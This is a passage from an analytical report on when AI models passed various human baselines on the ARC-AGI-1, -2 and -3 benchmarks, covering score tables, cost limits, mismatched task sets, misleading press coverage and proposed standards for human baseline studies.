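| Average, 60.2% (64.2% with three attempts) | o3 preview, 75.7% | 20 December 2024 | Semi-private, lower computing budget | No, people had the public set |
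| Prize target, 85% | o3 preview, 87.5% | 20 December 2024 | Semi-private, about 172 times the computing | Not a human score |
| Best individual, 98% | Claude Fable 5, 98.5% | 9 June 2026 at the latest | Semi-private | No, the person had the private set |
| **ARC-AGI-2** | | | | |
| Low estimate of the average, 53% | GPT-5.2 Pro, 54.2% | 11 December 2025 | Semi-private | Yes |
| Average in the launch table, 60% | Claude Opus 4.6, about 69% | 5 February 2026 | Semi-private | Yes |
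| Prize target, 85% | GPT-5.5, 85.0% | 23 April 2026 | Semi-private | Not a human score |
| Panel, 100% | None (best is GPT-6.2, 95.8%) | — | Semi-private | Yes |
| **ARC-AGI-3** | | | | |
| Average, about 48% | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% | September 2026 | Semi-private, standard harness | No, people had the public games |
| Median reference, 100% | GPT-6.2, 100.00% | 17 November 2026 | Semi-private, provider adapter | Yes |

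On ARC-AGI-1, the date when AI passed humans shifts by up to 18 months, depending on whether the human baseline is the average online worker or the best person tested. The later date could be too late, because ARC Prize's current results table begins with Claude Fable 5, and an older model may already have passed 98%.

The choice between averages matters much less on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4.6 passed both the 60% average in the launch table and the two-thirds that best fits the study's totals, so choosing 53%, 60% or 66% changes the date when AI passed the human average by at most eight weeks. Using the prize target instead puts the date another eleven weeks later, and AI has not yet met the panel's standard.

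The dates for the Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 scores are less certain than the others because they come from two websites that collect benchmark results.

Some scores were also at or just below a human line. GPT-5.2 Thinking, the cheaper version, scored 52.9%, equivalent to 63.5 tasks out of 120 and about a tenth of a task short of the 53% line. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, which some writers rounded to 85%, although it was half a task short. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, GPT-5.5 then scored exactly 85.0%, or 102 tasks. The standard error of such a score is about 3 points, so it makes little sense to say that GPT-5.5 had reached a level of ability that Deep Think had not.

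Outside software can also move up the date when AI reaches a human line. By 5 December, six days before GPT-5.2 came out, ARC Prize (2025) had verified a score of 54% for Poetiq's software running on Gemini 3 Pro. The same model scored 31% without the software.

#### The mixed comparison on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI's human figure of 48% is for the public games, while Astra played the hidden ones. People probably found the hidden games harder too, so the mismatch is unlikely to have helped Astra. But in the standard harness, Astra passed 48% only at the three highest reasoning-effort settings. With the provider adapter, it scored so far above 48% at every setting that a modest error in the human figure wouldn't matter.

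A comparison on the public games alone gives an earlier date. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that AVO, NVIDIA's system for running AI agents, scored 100% on all 25 public games in August. The human participants played the same games but under different conditions, since they had no such system to help them.

### What o3 did in December 2024

The first date in the table comes from a result that changed many people's expectations. Between 2020 and 2024, OpenAI's general models had gone from 0% on ARC-AGI-1 (GPT-3) to 5% (GPT-4o). Then ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported these scores for o3, a new model that reasoned at length before answering:

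| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Estimated cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | $167 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | $1,900 |

LeGris and colleagues gave the same 400 public evaluation tasks to online workers, who averaged 60.2% in two attempts. Even with the smaller budget, o3 scored 23 points higher. But OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training set, while the workers had done only one practice task. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without that training, so nobody could tell how much it helped.

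ARC Prize described o3 as "arguably approaching human-level performance" in this domain, although o3 was already well above the average human score. The foundation must have had a more capable person in mind. Its prediction in the same post that "a smart human" would score over 95% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2 with no training suggests this too, though it gave no test result for that figure.

#### The model that customers got

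OpenAI never released the version of o3 it previewed in December 2024. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model, which scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium in ARC Prize's tests. At high effort, it failed to return answers so often that ARC Prize left the results off the leaderboard. If the human line is the average person's score of 60.2%, the preview passed it in December 2024, but the released model did not pass it at low or medium effort.

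Released models were clearly above the line by November 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) gives 72.8% for GPT-5.1, and the forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) gives 75% for Gemini 3 Pro.

A limit on cost has a similar effect. The 87.5% run cost an estimated $456,000, far above the $10,000 allowed on ARC Prize's public leaderboard, so only the 75.7% score qualified. In November 2025, a preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the 87.5% score for an estimated $44 a task, about a hundredth of the cost. In December, GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5% for under $12 a task. ARC Prize called this a 390-fold gain in efficiency in a year, in a note quoted by the blogger Willison. Human testing had cost ARC Prize roughly $5 a task. If matching people includes matching their cost, even roughly, the 2024 crossing of the human line doesn't count.

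### How a prize target became a human score

The 85% line comes from the ARC Prize, a contest that Chollet and Knoop launched in 2024 with a grand prize for a program that scored 85% on the private set. When o3 passed that figure on the semi-private set, ARC Prize said it would keep the competition going until someone produced an efficient, open-source solution with the same score. At its higher setting, o3 cost too much to qualify and was not open-source.

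No human study produced the contest's 85% target. The closest result is the 83.8% that Johnson and colleagues measured in 2021, which was the usual human figure when the contest began. The organisers may have picked a round number just above it, though this is a guess. If so, they based the target on 40 tasks from the easier training set, with three attempts at each. A larger study published later in 2024 put the human average on the evaluation tasks about 20 points lower, but the organisers kept the target at 85%, even when the contest moved to ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles are harder for both people and machines.

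That is reasonable for a prize, since organisers can ask for whatever they think would be impressive, but some writers treat the figure as a measurement. Blockchain.News' *GPT-5.2 Surpasses Human Baseline on ARC-AGI-2* puts the human baseline at about 85% and attributes it to crowdsourced testing in Chollet's 2019 study, but the first published experiment with people came two years later. The figure also contradicts the article's headline, because GPT-5.2 Pro scored more than 30 points below 85% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.2 scored 86.2% on ARC-AGI-1, so the article may conflate the two benchmarks.

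Readers can also lose track of which tasks the target applies to. When Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, a commenter on Hacker News pointed out that the score came from the semi-private set, while the prize required 85% on the private one. Under the prize's rules, AI passed 85% in the 2026 contest, when Chen's offline system scored 91.25%, more than seven months after GPT-5.5 reached 85.0%.

### Claims that depend on the line

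Some claims hold whichever human line is used. In spring 2025, a forum post contrasted the released o3's 3% on ARC-AGI-2 with the average person's 60%, and took this as clear evidence that AI was far from human-level general intelligence. The contrast would have held with a human figure of 53% or 100%. But the post also forecast that models would be only somewhat better after two more years, and GPT-5.2 Pro passed 54% in less than eight months. A large gap between a model and any human line shows that the model is currently behind, but it doesn't show how long the gap will last.

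The launch of ARC-AGI-3 is a less clear case. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that all the leading models had scored below 1%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the best at 0.37%. The humans were untrained, but the reference was the second-best of about ten first-time players, so a typical untrained person would not have matched it either. The article explains this rule, so the headline would mislead only people who read no further. In March the models were so far behind that a lower reference would not have changed the story, but by September it would have.

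#### The "AGI era"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. It also quotes the ARC Prize Foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, who said that Astra had beaten the human reference on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Kamradt limited his claim to the benchmark, where the human reference is the median player among those who finished each level, a stricter standard than the average participant.

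TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* said that the benchmark numbers supported some of Brockman's confidence, and compared Astra's 99.9% with the average tester's 48%. This comparison mixes scores from hidden games and public ones. A reader might also conclude that Astra was about twice as good as a person at solving the games, but the score is based on squared action counts, so it cannot show this.

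No human line on ARC-AGI-3 could settle whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI has long defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while ARC Prize defines it as the ability to learn any skill as efficiently as a person can. The benchmark's games test a small part of the second definition and almost none of the first. ARC Prize saw the same score but declined to call Astra AGI, and Constantin quotes its co-founder Mike Knoop as saying that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about what AGI means and how much one benchmark can prove, and a better human baseline would not have resolved this.

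### Which line answers which question

The average human score is the right line for judging whether a model is as good as a typical person. Like a model's score, it is based on the share of tasks that one solver gets right, and unlike the best individual's score, it doesn't depend on one exceptional person. Apart from its sensitivity to pay and recruitment, its main weakness is that two solvers with the same average can fail very different tasks. In its more expensive setup, o3 beat the average online worker by 31 points on the public tasks, but it also failed about 34 tasks that ARC Prize described as straightforward for people. An employer deciding whether to trust a model with a job might care more about those failures than about the 31-point lead.

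The best individual's score is the natural standard for judging whether a model can do better than people can. Beating the average of paid volunteers is weak evidence of that, because many people also beat it. But the best score in a group depends on how many people took the test, and partly on luck. Suppose everyone in a group is equally able and would solve 90% of such puzzles in the long run, and each takes the same 100. The best of ten people will typically score about 94%, and the best of a hundred about 97%. The 98% for ARC-AGI-1 is the better of two results, so a larger group might well have produced a higher one.

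No one has measured an individual human score for ARC-AGI-2. The closest substitute is ARC Prize's guess that a smart person would score above 95%. By that guess, GPT-6 drew level with a smart person in September at 95.0%, and GPT-6.2 is still at about that level with 95.8%. Any stronger claim would be a stretch without test results from such people.

An expert baseline is harder to define for ARC than for a medical test, where the relevant comparison is usually with doctors. No profession specialises in ARC puzzles, and the foundation's survey found no clear link between performance and experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles. The obvious candidates for experts would be people who have practised on the public tasks, as the models probably have.

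The panel is the best human line for judging whether people can solve a task, because two solvers are enough to show that a puzzle can be solved. But a panel score of 100% is also the maximum, so a model can equal it and never exceed it. A comparison that uses the panel as its only human line therefore cannot show that AI is better than people. The panel works best task by task, as a check on the puzzles a model gets wrong.

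#### What share of people does the model beat?

The most useful measure may be the share of human plays that a model beats, which requires the full spread of individual results. The public games of ARC-AGI-3 allow a rough estimate. In the foundation's study, 197 of 342 plays ended before the player finished the game. A model that finishes a game in the median number of actions does better than all of those and about half of the 145 completed plays, or nearly four in five plays overall. The estimate is crude because the official reference is a median for each level, not for the whole game, but it is much easier to understand than "100%".

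A fuller calculation is possible because the foundation has published step-by-step records of these plays. *ARC-AGI-3* charts the efficiency of 1,614 completed levels from those records, and a researcher could use them to work out where any model's action count would fall.

The grid puzzles are harder to treat this way. Most participants in the online study of ARC-AGI-1 had only five tasks, and someone who solves 85% of such tasks on average would get all five right 44% of the time. The perfect scores in that study therefore don't show how many people would beat a model that scores 98.5%. The San Diego participants each tried about 33 test grids over one or more sessions, which makes their individual scores more precise, but the standard error for a person who solves two-thirds of them is still about 8 percentage points.

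Any bias in the sample also biases the percentile. If a system beats four in five plays by paid volunteers in San Francisco, that does not justify saying it is better than 80% of people.

### Standards for a human baseline

Other benchmarks have these problems too. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on research into measurement and AI evaluation to write a checklist for human baseline studies, then applied it to 115 published baselines. They concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm claims that a model had outperformed people. They recommend that researchers decide which population they mean, recruit enough people to represent it, give people and models comparable tasks and instructions, report the uncertainty, and release what data they can.

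The ARC studies do some of this well. They are large, and the foundation's two studies took place in person under supervision. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize gave people and models the same information about the games. It also announced its change of reference in April 2026, when models were still scoring too low to gain much from it.

The choice of population is a weaker point. *ARC-AGI-3* describes its participants as members of the general public whom the ARC Prize Foundation did not select for special training or ability. This avoids favouring experts, but the sample may still not represent the public. The foundation usually states its conclusions about "humans" without specifying a country, an age range or a level of interest in puzzles.

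How large a human sample needs to be depends on the figure being estimated. The 342 plays of the public games are plenty for estimating the average score. Even if every play had scored either 0 or 100, the standard error would be under 3 points, or somewhat more after allowing for the same people playing several games. The reference count for a single level rests on the few people who finished it. There were 1,614 completions across 183 levels, or about nine per level, and one heavily played game raises that average. The score for the best individual on ARC-AGI-1 comes from a sample of two people.

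The most obvious omission from the human line is its uncertainty. LeGris and colleagues published a range for their human average to account for participants who dropped out. ARC Prize's launch table for ARC-AGI-2 gave single figures, as did the forum posts and news stories that repeated them. Showing human performance as a band from 60% to 67% would have discouraged claims about the exact week in which AI overtook people.

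The easiest improvement would be for the foundation to publish its participants' average score on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3. It already has complete records of how they played, and the average would reveal nothing about the games. Journalists could then cite a human score for the same 55 games the models play, instead of using OpenAI's 48%, which comes from a different set.
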